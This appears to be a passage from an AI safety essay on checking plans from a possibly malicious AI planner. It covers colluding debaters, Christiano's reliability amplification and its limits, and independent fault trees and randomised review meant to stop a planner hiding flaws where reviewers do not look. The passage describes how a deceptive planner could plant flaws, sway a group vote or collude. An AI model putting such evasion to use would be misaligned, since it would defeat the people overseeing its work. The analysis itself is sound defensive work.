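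There may also be too few sources that really differ. A contributor to *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* objected that Drexler had imagined many specialised AI services, but that three big labs with three big models had emerged instead. How much the models differ matters more than the number of companies, and the studies of coding errors suggest that separately built models share many weaknesses.

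One commentator took a middle position, accepting Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups but expecting two unconstrained debaters to collude as they became more capable. This seems a reasonable reading of Drexler's own conditions, since two debaters who communicate freely fail to meet several of them. Nobody in the exchange offered measurements of how often such arrangements fail.

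### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed a way to combine agents that are usually trustworthy into a group that fails less often. His procedure, reliability amplification, draws three agents, each of which behaves well with probability 1 − ε and like an adversary with probability ε. They discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes.

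Two or more agents are bad with a probability of about 3ε², and then the group probably fails. Exactly one is bad with a probability of about 3ε. If w is the chance that its proposal wins, then

P(group fails) ≈ 3εw + 3ε²

If the good agents can't recognise a bad proposal, w is ⅓ and the group is no more reliable than one agent. If they always recognise it, the failure rate is only 3ε². At ε = 1% and w = 10%, the group fails 0.33% of the time. Applying the procedure again to three such groups lowers this to about 0.1%.

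Unlike ordinary voting, the procedure can work when there is more than one correct answer, but the good agents must be able to agree on one of them. In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents choose at random and those with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

The agents also need roughly equal abilities, which isn't the case when a planner is more capable than its reviewers. A malicious superintelligence in a group with two people would probably have far more influence than either of them. Even if it couldn't get a terrible proposal accepted, it could tip the choice between the other two proposals towards the one with a flaw that people can't see.

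Long plans create another difficulty because each agent may propose a first step that makes sense only as part of its own plan. Once the group picks a step, it depends on the agent that proposed it to continue. Christiano proposes that the agents work out a shared plan that any of them could continue, but discussing it leaves each agent less time to think about the decision.

The procedure also assumes that bad behaviour is rare on every input and independent between agents. Christiano treated questions on which agents usually fail as a separate problem, security amplification, which aims to make inputs that cause failure harder to find. He later noted that his main proposal for it couldn't work on its own. Copies of one model aren't independent, so if there is a 1% chance that training has made the model dishonest, there is also a 1% chance that at least two of three copies are dishonest,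 compared with 0.03% for three independent agents.

One objection to Christiano's wider programme, from a critique published by MIRI, is that there seems to be no concrete set-up in which all its parts work together. For plan review, it is enough to make the narrower objection that reliability amplification can reduce occasional lapses in otherwise trustworthy agents but can't make a group of copies trustworthy if the model they share isn't.

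### Keeping the planner out of its own checks

Fault trees, alternatives and measurements protect against a planner that inserts flaws deliberately only if they come from sources it doesn't influence. If the hospital's planner draws the fault tree, it can present two events as independent when one mistake causes both, which makes the calculated risk too low. If it also writes the fallback, it can put a flaw in both the plan and the fallback. The hospital should have someone else draw the tree, write the fallbacks, and decide which actions are irreversible and what must be true before each one.

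Those sources should also work from the hospital's original request, because an independent programmer given only the planner's table list will omit the allergies too.

An outside source can be useful even if it is much weaker than the planner. Suppose the planner writes both versions of a task and puts a flaw in each that reviewers miss half the time. Reviewers then miss both flaws 25% of the time. If a weaker source writes the second version instead, and 5% of its steps contain an accidental flaw that reviewers miss, both versions have an undetected flaw only 2.5% of the time. The weaker version helps only if the hospital can tell which version is right, or stops when the two disagree.

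The planner shouldn't be able to predict where reviewers will look most closely. Suppose they have time to examine ten of the 50 pairs thoroughly. They should choose the ten riskiest if flaws are accidental, but a planner that knows the ranking can put its flaws in the other pairs. If the reviewers instead pick ten pairs at random after the planner has submitted the plan, each pair has a 20% chance of being examined, whatever the planner does. They could also examine the five riskiest and pick the other five at random, which would give each remaining pair an 11% chance. Reviewers should examine all single points of failure rather than include them in the random selection.
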